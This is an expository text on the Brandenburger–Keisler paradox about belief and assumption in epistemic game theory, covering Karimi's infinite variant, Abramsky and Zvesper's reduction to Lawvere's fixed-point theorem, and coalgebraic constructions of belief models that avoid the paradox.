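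The argument about D is most of the proof, but D could still be empty, in which case nobody needs to assume it. To rule this out, suppose that a model is assumption-complete, and call a state of Bob's open if he considers all of Ann's states possible in it. A formula can define the set of all of Ann's states, so Bob has a state in which he assumes that set, and this state is open. "Bob's state is open" is then a nonempty predicate, so Ann has a state in which she believes it. By the same reasoning, Bob has a state in which he believes that Ann believes it, and Ann has a state x in which she believes that Bob believes that she believes it.

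This x is in D. If it were not, Ann in x would consider possible some state y in which Bob considers x possible. Given what Ann believes in x, Bob in y believes that she believes his state is open. Since he considers x possible, she does believe this in x, and since she considers y possible, y is open. Bob in y therefore considers every state of Ann's possible, so in every one of them she believes his state is open. By completeness, Ann has a state in which she considers all of Bob's states possible, so all of Bob's states are open. This contradicts the requirement that a belief model contain a state in which Bob rules something out.

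With D nonempty, completeness gives Bob a state in which he assumes D. "Bob assumes D" is then a nonempty definable predicate, so Ann has a state in which she assumes it and therefore believes it. But the two-step argument above shows that she has no such state.

The condition about ruling something out is essential. If Ann and Bob each have one state and consider each other's state possible, then D is empty and each player assumes the only nonempty predicate.

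The proof also shows where to look for gaps. In every belief model, at least one of these statements is true in some state of the player it describes, while the other player never assumes it:

- a statement that is always true
- Bob considers all of Ann's states possible
- Ann believes that Bob considers all of her states possible
- Bob believes that Ann believes that he considers all of her states possible
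- Ann believes that Bob's assumption is wrong
- Bob assumes that Ann believes that his assumption is wrong

Sometimes the last gap on this list is the only one, as in the simplest case of an example that Brandenburger and Keisler give. Ann has three states, c, d and e. Bob has seven, one for each nonempty set of Ann's states, and in each he assumes that set. In c, Ann considers all seven of Bob's states possible. In d, she considers only the state in which Bob assumes {c, d, e} possible, and in e, only the state in which he assumes {d}. D is then {e}. Bob has a state in which he assumes {e}, but Ann has no state in which she considers only that state possible, so she never believes that Bob assumes D.

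Bob has no gaps in this model. We can always make one player's beliefs about the other complete by giving that player a state for every nonempty set of the other's states. The contradiction appears only when both players' beliefs must be complete at once, which is why Brandenburger and Keisler call the problem intrinsically multi-player.

Brandenburger and Keisler read their theorem as a limit on the analysis of games. Theorists describe a game in a language such as first-order logic, and it seems arbitrary to deny the players that language. But if the players have it, they can think about some statements that they cannot assume.

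How much this matters depends on whether players need to be able to think about D. D is an unusual predicate because what Ann believes about Bob in state x refers back to x itself. Brandenburger and Keisler point out that D does not have the form "Ann believes φ", where φ is a fixed statement about Bob. Yamada (2026), in *The Sources of Unknowability and Self-refutation in Epistemic and Dynamic Epistemic Logic*, notes that the property defining D cannot be expressed in modal logic, the standard logic of belief, but can be expressed in hybrid logic, which has names for individual states. The theorem therefore does not rule out models that are complete for weaker languages.

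### Why the argument needs "assumes"

If we replace "assumes" with "believes", the sentence says only that Ann believes that Bob believes D, and a small model makes it true. Ann considers only u possible in state 1 and only v possible in state 2. Bob considers only 2 possible in u and only 1 possible in v. Ann never considers possible a state in which Bob considers her actual state possible, so D contains both 1 and 2. Bob believes D in u, because the only state he considers possible there is 2, which is in D. Ann considers only u possible in state 1, so in that state she believes that Bob believes D.

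The proof fails here in the case where x is in D. Someone who assumes D has to consider every state in D possible, but a person can believe D while ruling out some of those states, including the one Ann is in. In state 1, Ann is sure that Bob believes D and that he has ruled out state 1, and these beliefs do not conflict.

This model is complete in a weaker sense, since for every nonempty predicate on one player's states, the other player has a state in which they believe it. Any nonempty set of Bob's states contains u or v, and Ann has one state in which she is certain of u and another in which she is certain of v. Brandenburger and Keisler proved that such models exist for games with any sets of strategies.

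The word "believes", by contrast, is not needed. Anyone who assumes something also believes it, and Brandenburger and Keisler showed that the impossibility remains if the language has a word for "assumes" but not for "believes".

The paradox also resembles G. E. Moore's paradox about the sentence "It is raining but I don't believe it". The sentence can be true, yet it seems that nobody can believe it of themselves. Yamada compares the two paradoxes and finds that they depend on different conditions. Moore's sentence is unbelievable only to people who, whenever they believe something, believe that they believe it. To see how someone else could believe it, suppose there are two states, dry and rainy, and that in each of them Ann considers only the other possible. When it is dry, she believes that it is raining. She also believes that she does not believe this, because in the rainy state she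 would believe that it is dry. So she believes Moore's sentence.

Whether or not Ann has any insight into her own beliefs, she cannot believe that Bob assumes D. Yamada's proof requires only that each player always considers something possible, and Yamada traces the contradiction to diagonalisation. Yamada still counts the paradox as Moorean in a broader sense, but that sense covers every statement a person cannot know.

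### Why game theorists want complete models

Whether a bidder can hold this particular belief is unlikely to matter to anyone studying an auction, but game theorists care about completeness because some of their explanations of rational play depend on it. The clearest case involves admissibility, the requirement that a player avoid weakly dominated strategies. One strategy weakly dominates another if it never does worse and sometimes does better. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the difficulty with a game due to Larry Samuelson, in which the first number in each cell is Ann's payoff and the second is Bob's.

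| | Bob goes left | Bob goes right |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann goes up** | 1, 1 | 1, 0 |
| **Ann goes down** | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |

Up weakly dominates down, because the two are equally good for Ann if Bob goes left, but up is better if he goes right. If Bob concludes that Ann will go up, he should go left. Repeatedly removing weakly dominated strategies in this way leaves only up and left.

But if Ann is certain that Bob will go left, up and down both give her 1, and Bob no longer has a reason to rule out down. Ann's reason to avoid down was that Bob might go right, and by the same reasoning she has now concluded that he won't. Removing strategies in rounds therefore conflicts with caution, because it requires players to rule things out and a cautious player rules nothing out.

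In *Admissibility in Games*, Brandenburger, Friedenberg and Keisler (2008) resolved the conflict by giving each player a ranked list of hypotheses. Bob's initial hypothesis might be that Ann goes up, and his secondary one that she goes down. He considers the secondary hypothesis infinitely less likely but does not discard it. They also adapted the notion of assuming so that, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains it, a player assumes an event if they consider it infinitely more likely than its not happening.

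Caution then applies to beliefs as well as choices. If Ann considers everything possible, she should consider it possible that Bob does not. The model therefore needs states in which Bob is cautious, careless, mistaken about Ann, and so on. A complete model includes all of these, so the theorist doesn't have to choose among them. Brandenburger and Keisler mention a second analysis that uses completeness, Pierpaolo Battigalli and Marciano Siniscalchi's 2002 account of how players interpret surprising moves. In games where players move in turn and see every earlier move, both analyses lead to the outcome found by reasoning backwards from the last move, provided that certain payoffs are not tied.

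Both analyses make topological assumptions about the model that in effect restrict what the players can express, so the impossibility theorem does not refute either one. The theorem does mean that a theorist who asks for a model with "all possible beliefs" has to say which beliefs count.

More recent work suggests that completeness was not quite the right requirement. Friedenberg and Keisler (2020) describe it as a standard assumption in modern treatments of a related procedure, and a way to make the model rich enough. But a model can contain every belief about the other player's types and still lack some hierarchies of beliefs about beliefs. *Cautious Belief and Iterated Admissibility* (2023) adapts an argument of Friedenberg and Keisler's to show that, because of these omissions, a complete model may contain no state that meets the conditions meant to justify iterated admissibility.

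### A version with infinitely many players

The original sentence describes Bob's assumption by referring to that same assumption, so self-reference seems to cause the paradox. In 1993 the philosopher Stephen Yablo tried to construct a liar paradox without self-reference. He imagined an infinite list of sentences, each of which says that all the later ones are untrue. If any sentence on the list is true, then all the later ones are untrue, including the next. But the next sentence says only that the ones after it are untrue, so it is true, which is a contradiction. Hence no sentence on the list is true. But then what each sentence says is correct, so every sentence is true, which is also a contradiction.

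*A Non-Self-Referential Paradox in Epistemic Game Theory* (Karimi, 2017) combines this with the Brandenburger–Keisler paradox. In the resulting paradox, there are infinitely many pairs of players, A₁ and B₁, A₂ and B₂, and so on. Each A believes that their partner B assumes that in every later pair, A believes that B's assumption is wrong.

Suppose A₁ does not believe that B₁'s assumption is wrong. Karimi infers that A₁ considers it right, and therefore that in every later pair A believes B's assumption is wrong. That includes A₂. But A₂ thinks that B₂ assumes the same thing about the pairs after theirs, and this assumption is true, so A₂ must also consider it right, which is a contradiction. If A₁ does believe that B₁'s assumption is wrong, then in some later pair A does not believe that B's assumption is wrong, and the same reasoning applies starting from that pair.

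This argument doesn't clearly separate what a player believes from what is true. Karimi's formal version is easier to check. It replaces the infinite sequence of pairs with Ann and Bob at successive times, and lets what they consider possible change over time. Karimi claims that Ann has no state x in which, at every time from now on, she believes that Bob assumes that she will be in D at all later times.

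Suppose she had one, and suppose first that there is a time n after which x is always in D. At time n + 1, Ann considers possible only states in which Bob considers possible exactly those of her states that are in D from then on. Those include x, so x is not in D at time n + 1, which contradicts the supposition. So there is no time after which x is always in D. But then, at every time, Bob rules out x in every state that Ann considers possible. This puts x in D at every time from now on, which we have just shown to be impossible.

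Karimi's variant therefore needs infinitely many players or times, where the original needed two people at one time, and no statement in it refers to its own position in the sequence. The conclusion is the same, that no model of this kind is complete. But the variant may not eliminate self-reference. Philosophers still dispute whether Yablo's list is circular, and at each time D still depends on whether Bob considers Ann's actual state possible, so the loop from Ann to Bob and back remains.

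## How Abramsky and Zvesper derive the paradox from Lawvere's theorem

Abramsky and Zvesper used this loop from Ann to Bob and back to connect the paradox with Lawvere's theorem. Yanofsky had applied the theorem to many paradoxes, but each involves a single table in which items apply to items of the same kind. Brandenburger and Keisler's paradox involves two tables, neither of which has a diagonal, and Abramsky and Zvesper described its relation to the theorem as an open question. They answered it by joining the two tables into one whose rows and columns both represent Ann's states.

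The paper circulated in 2010. Abramsky and Zvesper published a version with the same lemmas in conference proceedings in 2012 and a journal version in 2015.

### The Basic Lemma

Let p be any predicate on Ann's states. Suppose that in some state x₀, Ann considers at least one of Bob's states possible and believes that Bob assumes p. The Basic Lemma is that x₀ satisfies p exactly when Ann, in x₀, considers it possible that Bob considers x₀ possible, that is, when there is a state y of Bob's with both Ra(x₀, y) and Rb(y, x₀).

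1. If x₀ is in p, take any y that Ann considers possible in x₀. In y Bob assumes p, so he considers every state in p possible, including x₀.
2. If some y satisfies both relations, then in y Bob assumes p and considers x₀ possible. Since he considers only states in p possible, x₀ is in p.

This is Brandenburger and Keisler's two-step argument with an arbitrary predicate in place of D, and for most predicates it leads to no contradiction. In their model with three states for Ann and seven for Bob, when Ann is in state e, the only state of Bob's that she considers possible is the one in which he assumes {d}, so she believes that he assumes {d}. Her state e is not in {d}, and she is sure that he has ruled it out, as the lemma requires. In state d she believes that Bob assumes {c, d, e}. Her state d is in that set, and she thinks that he considers it possible.

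The lemma fails if Ann considers none of Bob's states possible. She then believes everything about him, including that he assumes p, because she considers no state possible in which it is false. No y satisfies Ra(x₀, y), yet x₀ may be in p.

### From the lemma to a fixed point

Let q(x) be the statement "there is a y such that Ra(x, y) and Rb(y, x)". The diagonal predicate D contains the states for which q is false. Let O be any operation on truth values, and define p(x) = O(q(x)).

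Suppose Ann has a state x₀ in which she considers something possible and believes that Bob assumes this p. Then q(x₀) and p(x₀) have the same truth value by the Basic Lemma, and p(x₀) = O(q(x₀)) by the definition of p. So q(x₀) = O(q(x₀)), which means q(x₀) is a fixed point of O. These are the steps of Lawvere's proof, with q in place of the diagonal and O in place of α.

With only two truth values there are four possible operations.

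| O | p | What follows about x₀ |
|---|---|---|
| leaves every truth value as it is | Ann's states outside D | nothing: q(x₀) may be true or false |
| always gives "true" | all of Ann's states | q(x₀) is true |
| always gives "false" | the empty predicate | q(x₀) is false |
| negation | D | a contradiction |

If O is negation, no truth value is a fixed point, so Ann has no such state x₀, which is the Brandenburger–Keisler paradox. If O always gives "false", Bob would have to assume the empty predicate, meaning he would consider nothing possible. Brandenburger and Keisler exclude such states from their models, while Abramsky and Zvesper allow them.

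We must define p before x₀, because our choice of x₀ depends on p. If the definition of p referred to x₀, the argument would be circular. It doesn't, because q(x) is a condition on an arbitrary state x. Self-reference enters only when we substitute Ann's state x₀ for x.

The lemma covers only the core of the impossibility theorem. Brandenburger and Keisler also had to derive the state x₀ from assumption-completeness and prove that D is not empty.

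### Regular logic

Abramsky and Zvesper then found that the argument uses only a small part of first-order logic, called regular logic. Every statement in regular logic has the form "for all values of the variables, if φ then ψ", where φ and ψ are built from atomic formulas using only "and" and "there is".

It isn't obvious that regular logic can express "Ann believes that Bob assumes p", since assuming p means considering possible all the states in p and no others. But two regular statements together express it, and a third adds that Ann considers something possible. In these statements, c is a name for the state x₀:

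- If Ra(c, y) and Rb(y, x), then p(x).
- If Ra(c, y) and p(x), then Rb(y, x).
- There is a y such that Ra(c, y).

To prove the Basic Lemma from these, substitute c for x. If p(c) holds, take a y such that Ra(c, y). The second statement gives Rb(y, c), so q(c) holds. If q(c) holds, the first statement gives p(c).

The argument so far doesn't use negation, which comes in only if we choose it as O. The paradox therefore also holds in intuitionistic logic, which doesn't assume that every statement is either true or false. The two-step argument about D splits into the case where Ann's state is in D and the case where it isn't. Abramsky and Zvesper's version doesn't need this split. It proves that q(c) is equivalent to its own negation, which is a contradiction in intuitionistic logic too. If q(c) held, its negation would also hold, so q(c) does not hold. But then its negation holds, and since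 the two are equivalent, q(c) holds as well.

The proof uses so little logic that the result also holds outside the category of sets. Regular logic can be interpreted in any regular category, which Abramsky and Zvesper describe as a category with a good calculus of relations. In the category of groups, for example, a predicate on a group is a subgroup, and a relation between two groups is a subgroup of their product. "And" corresponds to intersecting two subgroups, and "there is" to projecting a subgroup of the product onto one of its factors. Both operations give subgroups. "Not" cannot be interpreted as the complement, because the complement of a subgroup lacks the identity element and so is never a subgroup.

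Compact Hausdorff spaces, such as the interval [0, 1], form another regular category. Its predicates are closed sets, which contain all their limit points. Intersections and projections of these sets are also closed, but their complements usually aren't.

This range of examples is a little less impressive than it looks. The truth values in a category are the predicates on its terminal object. For groups, the terminal object is the one-element group, which has only one subgroup, so there is only one truth value. Every operation on truth values then has a fixed point, and the lemma has no interesting consequence for groups. Compact Hausdorff spaces have two truth values, but negation is not an available operation, so the lemma does not produce a contradiction there either.

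The lemma does produce one in a topos, a category similar enough to the category of sets to have an object of truth values and a negation. In every topos except the trivial one, where true and false coincide, Ann cannot believe that Bob assumes D. This holds even in toposes that have many truth values and do not obey the law that every statement is true or false.

For categories without negation, the lemma is more useful for explaining why no contradiction arises. An operation O is monotone if O(S) implies O(T) whenever S implies T. Every operation built from "and", "or" and "there is" is monotone, but negation is not. If the truth values form a complete lattice, an ordered set in which every collection of members has a least upper bound and a greatest lower bound, then every monotone operation on them has a fixed point by the Tarski–Knaster theorem. Players whose language lacks negation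 may therefore avoid the paradox.

### Lawvere's theorem for relations

Lawvere's theorem is about functions from A × A to V, while Ann's and Bob's beliefs are relations. For sets, with {0, 1} as V, this is only a difference in notation, since a relation can be written as a function that gives 1 for the pairs where it holds and 0 for the rest. But a regular category may have no object of truth values to use as V. Abramsky and Zvesper therefore restated the theorem using only relations and predicates.

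Let R be a relation on X. As before, an item of X represents a predicate when the item's row in R matches the predicate. Abramsky and Zvesper replace α with an operator τ that turns each predicate on an object into a predicate on the same object. The operator must commute with substitution, meaning that applying τ to a predicate and then substituting an item gives the same result as substituting the item first and then applying τ.

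Higuchi stresses this condition because it is easy to overlook. Suppose X has two items, 1 and 2, and an operation on predicates swaps them, so that {1} becomes {2}. Whether 1 is in the new predicate depends on whether 2 was in the old one. The operation therefore doesn't act on truth values, so we cannot ask which truth value it leaves unchanged. If an operation commutes with substitution, whether x is in the new predicate depends only on whether x was in the old one. For sets, this leaves only the four operations in the table above.

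In the relational form of Lawvere's theorem, if every predicate on X has an item that represents it, then every such τ has a fixed point among the truth values. The proof is the earlier one with τ in place of α. If p(x) = τ(R(x, x)) and c is an item that represents p, then p(c) is a fixed point of τ.

The proof compares c's row with p only at c itself, so it is enough that for every p there is some c such that R(c, c) = p(c). Abramsky and Zvesper call this condition very weak point-surjectivity. The condition is very weak because, for a relation on a set, the only predicate without such a c is the flipped diagonal, which disagrees with the diagonal at every item. Every other predicate has one, even if it appears nowhere in the table.

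This lemma doesn't use "there is". The two-person argument does, and in this respect it needs a richer setting than Lawvere's.

Roberts also put Lawvere's theorem into regular logic, but he kept the functions f and α and relaxed the requirement that some item represent p. An object in a category can be nonempty and still have no points. For example, in the category of sets with a symmetry, the set {a, b} has no points if its symmetry swaps a and b, because the symmetry must leave a point where it is. Roberts lets such an object supply the representing item, and the fixed point then exists in the same looser sense. Abramsky and Zvesper require an actual point, which for them is a particular state of Ann's.

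### Joining the two belief relations

We can now combine Ann's relation with Bob's to define a relation R on Ann's own states, where R(x, x′) holds if some y satisfies both Ra(x, y) and Rb(y, x′). That is, in x Ann considers it possible that Bob considers x′ possible. To find the row for x, we take each of Bob's states that Ann considers possible in x, list the states of hers that he considers possible in it, and combine the lists.

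The diagonal of this table is q, since R(x, x) is the statement that some y satisfies both Ra(x, y) and Rb(y, x). D is the diagonal with its truth values flipped.

In the earlier two-state model, Ann considers only u possible whichever of her two states she is in, and Bob considers only 1 possible in u. The two rows of the composite table are therefore identical.

| | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **1** | 1 | 0 |
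| **2** | 1 | 0 |

The diagonal is 1, 0, and flipping it gives 0, 1, which is the predicate {2}. Neither row is 0, 1, so no state of Ann's represents D. Bob assumes {2} in state v, but this doesn't help, because Ann never considers v possible and nothing from v enters the table. Only {2} disagrees with the diagonal at both 1 and 2. The predicate {1, 2} and the empty predicate have no rows either, but they pass the weaker test, because {1, 2} agrees with the diagonal at 1 and the empty predicate agrees with it at 2.

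Earlier, we tried to repair this model by adding a state 3 in which Ann considers only v possible. The composite table then becomes:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| **2** | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| **3** | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The new row does pick out {2}, but adding it also added a column to the table. The flipped diagonal is now 0, 1, 1, which doesn't match any row. If we change v so that its row is 0, 1, 1, the last entry on the diagonal becomes 1. The flipped diagonal is then 0, 1, 0, so the missing row is {2} again.

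Suppose that in state x₀ Ann considers at least one of Bob's states possible and believes that Bob assumes p. Then in each of Bob's states that she considers possible, the states of hers that he considers possible are exactly those in p. The row for x₀ pools these identical sets, so it is p. If Ann has such a state for every predicate p, then every predicate has a row in R, and the relational form of Lawvere's theorem gives every operator a fixed point. Negation has no fixed point, so for at least one predicate Ann has no such state.

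The composite leaves out some of what Ann believes, so the reduction proves slightly more than the original paradox. Suppose that in some state Ann thinks Bob assumes either {a} or {b}, but doesn't know which. Her row is then {a, b}, though she does not believe that Bob assumes {a, b}. Since no row can equal D, D cannot be {a, b}. In general, the union of the sets Ann thinks Bob might assume can never equal D, whether or not she believes he assumes one particular set.

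The composite also shows why "believes" cannot replace "assumes". In the earlier model where Ann believes that Bob believes D, the rows of the composite are 0, 1 and 1, 0. The diagonal is 0, 0, so D is {1, 2}. Each row picks out a subset of D, which is all that believing requires, but neither subset equals D, as assuming would require.

### Longer chains of belief

Nothing in this construction depends on there being two relations. Suppose Ann has beliefs about Bob, Bob about Carol, and Carol about Ann. The composite R(x, x′) then holds when, in x, Ann considers it possible that Bob considers it possible that Carol considers x′ possible. The flipped diagonal contains the states in which Ann is sure that Bob is sure that Carol has ruled out Ann's actual state. The sentence that cannot be true is:

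> Ann believes that Bob believes that Carol assumes that Ann believes that Bob believes that Carol's assumption is wrong.

Here D is the predicate "Ann believes that Bob believes that Carol's assumption is wrong". Suppose that in state x Ann believes that Bob believes that Carol assumes D. A state of Carol's is reachable from x if Bob considers it possible in some state of his that Ann considers possible in x. Carol assumes D in every reachable state. If x is in D, she therefore considers x possible in every reachable state, but x is in D only if she has ruled it out there. If x is not in D, she considers x possible in some reachable state. She assumes D there, so x is in D, which is again a contradiction.

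The first half of this argument needs a chain of states that the players consider possible. Abramsky and Zvesper therefore require that Ann consider some state of Bob's possible and believe that Bob considers some state of Carol's possible. Each additional player adds one such condition. These conditions always hold in Brandenburger and Keisler's models, because every player there always considers some state possible.

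The general result covers any chain of the form "A₁ believes that A₂ believes that ... Aₙ believes that B assumes p", where p is a predicate on A₁'s states. If A₁ has a suitable state for every p, then every p has a row in the composite of the relations along the chain, and the relational theorem applies. The same player may appear more than once, so Ann and Bob alone can form chains of any even length.

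At the other extreme, the chain can consist of Ann alone, with a relation linking each of her states to the states she considers possible in it. "Ann assumes p" then means that her current state represents p in the sense of Lawvere's theorem, and the flipped diagonal contains the states that she rules out while she is in them. The impossible sentence becomes "Ann assumes that her assumption is wrong". Abramsky and Zvesper conclude that the one-person version of the Brandenburger–Keisler argument is the relational form of Lawvere's theorem.

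### Why "believes" comes before "assumes"

To explain the seemingly arbitrary pattern "Ann believes that Bob assumes", Abramsky and Zvesper asked which property Ann's relation must have for the composite of their two relations to inherit the completeness of Bob's.

Abramsky and Zvesper work here with ordinary sets and give each set its own collection of nonempty predicates. A relation from A to B is assumption-complete if every predicate in B's collection is assumed by some state in A, meaning that the states it considers possible are exactly those that satisfy the predicate. The relation is belief-complete if, for every predicate in B's collection, some state in A believes it and considers at least one state possible. Assumption-completeness implies belief-completeness, because a state that assumes a nonempty predicate also believes it and considers at least one state possible.

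Now suppose that Ann's relation to Bob is belief-complete, that Bob's relation to a third set C is assumption-complete, and that for each predicate p in C's collection, the predicate "Bob assumes p" is in the collection for Bob's states. By their Composition Lemma, the composite relation from Ann to C is then assumption-complete. For each p in C's collection, Ann has a state in which she believes that Bob assumes p and considers at least one of Bob's states possible. As before, her row in the composite is then p.

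Without the condition about "Bob assumes p", Bob might have a state for every predicate while Ann has no thoughts about which one he assumes. In a first-order language the condition holds automatically, because if a formula defines p, another formula defines "Bob assumes p".

When C is the set of Ann's own states, the Composition Lemma gives another proof of Brandenburger and Keisler's impossibility theorem. Suppose a belief model is assumption-complete for its first-order language. The composite has a row for every nonempty predicate on Ann's states that the language can define. D is definable but has no row, so it must be empty. But Brandenburger and Keisler show separately that D is not empty, so no such model exists.

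The main theorem of this part is a converse to the Composition Lemma. Suppose that whenever a relation from Bob to some set C is assumption-complete and "Bob assumes p" is always in the collection for his states, the composite relation from Ann to C is assumption-complete too. Then Ann's relation to Bob is belief-complete. Together with the lemma, this means that Ann's relation to Bob preserves assumption-completeness under composition exactly when it is belief-complete.

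If there is a predicate on Bob's states that Ann never believes, the proof constructs a C for which the composite is not assumption-complete. In the two-state model, for instance, Ann considers only u possible, so she never believes that Bob is in v. Let C be the two sides of a coin, with {heads} as the only predicate in its collection, and let Bob be certain of heads in v and of tails in u. Bob's relation to the coin is assumption-complete for this collection, since he assumes {heads} in v. But the composite row is {tails} in both of Ann's states, so the composite is not assumption-complete. For any other predicate that Ann never believes, Bob is certain of heads in the states that satisfy it and of tails in the others. A state of Ann's then has the row {heads} only if she believes the predicate and considers something possible.

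This explains the form of the sentence. The last player in the chain must assume, because only assuming determines a whole row. For every earlier player, believing is enough, and by the converse theorem nothing weaker is enough in general. Two successive belief-complete relations are not enough. In the model with the rows 0, 1 and 1, 0, both players' relations are belief-complete for all nonempty predicates, yet {1, 2} has no row.

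Abramsky and Zvesper called this a "rather definitive" account of why the argument takes the form it does. That seems a little strong, because the proof of the converse depends on putting only {heads} in the coin's collection. In game theory the collections normally come from a language, and a language with "not" and "or" that can express "heads" can also express "heads or tails". Bob never assumes that in this example, so his relation to the coin would no longer be assumption-complete, and the example would prove nothing about Ann. Abramsky and Zvesper acknowledged that they needed to be free to choose any collection of predicates, and wrote that a more general result would be useful.

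### The questions the paper set out to answer

Abramsky and Zvesper open the paper with four questions and claim substantial answers to three of them. They ask where the believes–assumes pattern comes from and whether the two-person argument reduces to a one-person argument. It reduces completely, and for sets the reduction also works in reverse. Given any relation R on Ann's states, let Bob's states be copies of hers. In each state x, let Ann consider only the copy of x possible, and let Bob, in that copy, consider possible exactly the states in x's row of R. The composite is then R. Every one-person table therefore arises from some pair of players, so neither argument is stronger than the other.

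Abramsky and Zvesper also extended the argument to any number of players, using the composite relations to build long chains from short ones. They then gave a general way to construct belief models that are complete for weaker languages, using methods from coalgebra, a branch of category theory that describes systems by how their states unfold.

Abramsky and Zvesper left open the broad question of whether mathematical structures and arguments in general have interactive versions, with the Brandenburger–Keisler paradox as one example. They suggested only that the paradox is a good place to start. Their reduction gives some reason to doubt that they do, since it shows that the two-person argument is the one-person argument applied to a composite table. The second player adds a new way for the table to arise and new conditions on what each player must be able to believe, but the contradiction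 still comes from Cantor's argument.

The 2012 version of Abramsky and Zvesper's paper ends with a new passage that proposes coalgebra as a general theory of systems that refer to themselves, with possible applications in biology and economics. The journal version also cites a coalgebraic analysis of subgame-perfect equilibria, which are combinations of strategies that remain Nash equilibria from every point in a game onwards.

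## Belief models that avoid the paradox

Coalgebra also gives a method for building belief models that are assumption-complete for a limited class of predicates. The class has to leave out D, the predicate "Ann believes that Bob's assumption is wrong", because Ann can never believe that Bob assumes it. Logicians have kept D out by removing negation from the players' language and by limiting directly which sets a player can assume. They have also tried changing the logic so that D does no harm. (Replacing true and false with probabilities is another option, which reflective oracles use.)

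### Languages without negation

Players without negation may avoid the paradox because, by the Tarski–Knaster theorem, every monotone operation O on a complete lattice of truth values has a fixed point. The proof shows that the greatest lower bound m of all v for which O(v) ≤ v is a fixed point, where v ≤ w means that v implies w.

1. For any v in the collection, m ≤ v. Since O is monotone, O(m) ≤ O(v) ≤ v.
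2. So O(m) lies below everything in the collection, which means O(m) ≤ m.
3. Applying O to both sides gives O(O(m)) ≤ O(m). So O(m) is in the collection too, and m ≤ O(m).
4. Therefore O(m) = m.

The theorem removes the contradiction, but it doesn't show that a complete model exists. Brandenburger and Keisler constructed one for any finite or countable sets of strategies. Their model is assumption-complete for its positive language, whose formulas use the model's relations and "and", "or", "for every", "there is", "believes" and "assumes". They had to add "believes" and "assumes" separately because defining them requires "if". "If A then B" means "not A, or B", and the positive language has no "not".

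In the construction, a type is an infinite sequence of 0s and 1s, and two sequences are close if they agree on a long initial stretch. A state is a strategy together with a type. Each type assumes a nonempty compact set of the other player's states, and in these spaces the compact sets are the same as the closed sets. The nonempty compact sets of Bob's states form a compact metric space, and a standard theorem gives a continuous function from the 0–1 sequences onto any such space. Brandenburger and Keisler use such a function to assign each of Ann's types the set it assumes, so every nonempty compact set of Bob's states has a type of Ann's that assumes it. They do the same for Bob's types.

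They then show that every positive formula defines a compact set. "And", "or" and "there is" correspond to intersections, finite unions and projections, which all keep compact sets compact, as do "for every", "believes" and "assumes". This model has uncountably many states, but a standard result in logic yields a countable model from it that is still complete for the positive language.

The complement of D is the set of states in which Ann considers possible some state in which Bob considers her actual state possible. This definition is positive, so the complement is closed. But D cannot be closed. It is nonempty by the earlier argument about open states, so if it were closed, Bob would assume it in some state y. The set containing only y is also closed, so Ann would have a type in which she considers only y possible, and she would then believe that Bob assumes D.

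So D resembles the set of numbers below ½, which doesn't include its edge, ½. Bob can still believe D, for instance by considering only one state in D possible, but D can't be all he believes. The closest he can come to assuming D is to assume D together with its edge.

Abramsky and Zvesper suggest, as a general explanation, that positive logics avoid such paradoxes because their operations are monotone. The explanation does not quite fit this language, because "assumes" is not monotone. If Bob assumes that Ann is in Paris, he does not assume the weaker claim that she is in France.

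The positive language can even negate some sentences. Let p be a positive predicate that holds in some but not all of Ann's states, such as "Ann goes up", and let S be a positive sentence about the model as a whole. Consider the sentence "Bob has a state in which he assumes p and also assumes 'p or S'". If S is false, "p or S" is the same predicate as p, and the sentence is true. If S is true, "p or S" holds in all of Ann's states, so Bob can't assume both, and the sentence is false. Defining D in this way would require S to vary with Ann's state, which the language prevents because what Bob assumes has to be a fixed predicate. The language is known to be safe because of the compactness proof.

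### Solving for the types

A much cruder restriction that also works is to give the players a language with no words for what anyone considers possible. Brandenburger and Keisler show that completeness is then easy to achieve if each player has infinitely many states. Given a countable vocabulary, there are at most countably many predicates to assume, so one can distribute them among the states. But players then can't make assumptions about each other's beliefs, and game theorists want to study those assumptions.

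Abramsky and Zvesper instead begin with the sets a player can assume. Let Sa and Sb be Ann's and Bob's strategies, and Ta and Tb their types. For any collection X of states, let P(X) be the sets of those states that a player can assume. The types have to solve two equations at once:

- Ta ≅ P(Sb × Tb)
- Tb ≅ P(Sa × Ta)

The sign ≅ means that the two sides match one to one, in a way that preserves any structure they have. Each of Ann's types corresponds to exactly one set that she can assume about Bob, and the same holds for Bob, so any solution is assumption-complete for P. If P included every subset, there would be no solution, because by Cantor's theorem Ta would have to be larger than Tb and Tb larger than Ta.

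Even with a smaller P, the equations may have several solutions. For example, if a player must always consider something possible, having no types is a solution. Coalgebra provides a way to choose a canonical one. A coalgebra for P consists of a set X of Ann's types, a set Y of Bob's types, and a function that sends each of Ann's types to a set in P(Sb × Y) and each of Bob's to a set in P(Sa × X). This is an ordinary belief model with strategies, like the one with types A1, A2, B1 and B2. A map between models must preserve what each type considers possible. A model is final if every model has exactly one map into it.

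A final coalgebra always solves the equations, by Lambek's lemma. Let T be the final pair of type sets, and let F(T) be the pair on the right-hand sides of the equations. F(T) is also a belief model, so it has a map into T. Going from T to F(T) and back is a map from T to itself. T is final, so it has only one map to itself, and the round trip must be the identity. A similar argument works for the round trip that starts from F(T), so T and F(T) are isomorphic.

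Abramsky and Zvesper construct the final model by starting with one type for each player and applying the right-hand sides repeatedly. The table shows the first stages when each player has two strategies and always considers something possible.

| Stage | What Ann's type specifies | Number of types |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | nothing | 1 |
| 1 | which of Bob's choices she considers possible | 3 |
| 2 | which combinations of Bob's choice and his stage-1 type she considers possible | 63 |
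| 3 | which combinations of Bob's choice and his stage-2 type she considers possible | 2¹²⁶ − 1, or about 8.5 × 10³⁷ |

At stage 2, for instance, Bob has two choices and three types, which makes six combinations and 2⁶ − 1 = 63 nonempty sets of them. Dropping the last level of detail from a type gives a type at the stage before. A limit stage follows all the finite stages. There, a type is an infinite sequence with one entry from each finite stage, each agreeing with the next. If applying the right-hand sides again neither adds nor removes anything, the final model is complete. Otherwise the construction continues from there.

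Economists had already built spaces of Harsanyi types in layers like this. Brandenburger and Keisler knew of no general account of how such universal models relate to complete ones, and Abramsky and Zvesper proposed using final coalgebras to give one. Their three examples differ in the sets that P allows.

### Small sets

In the first example, a player can assume any set with fewer than κ members, where κ is an inaccessible cardinal. This means that κ is an infinite size, that any set smaller than κ has fewer than κ subsets, and that the union of fewer than κ sets, each smaller than κ, is also smaller than κ. The usual axioms of set theory, if consistent, cannot prove that an uncountable cardinal of this kind exists.

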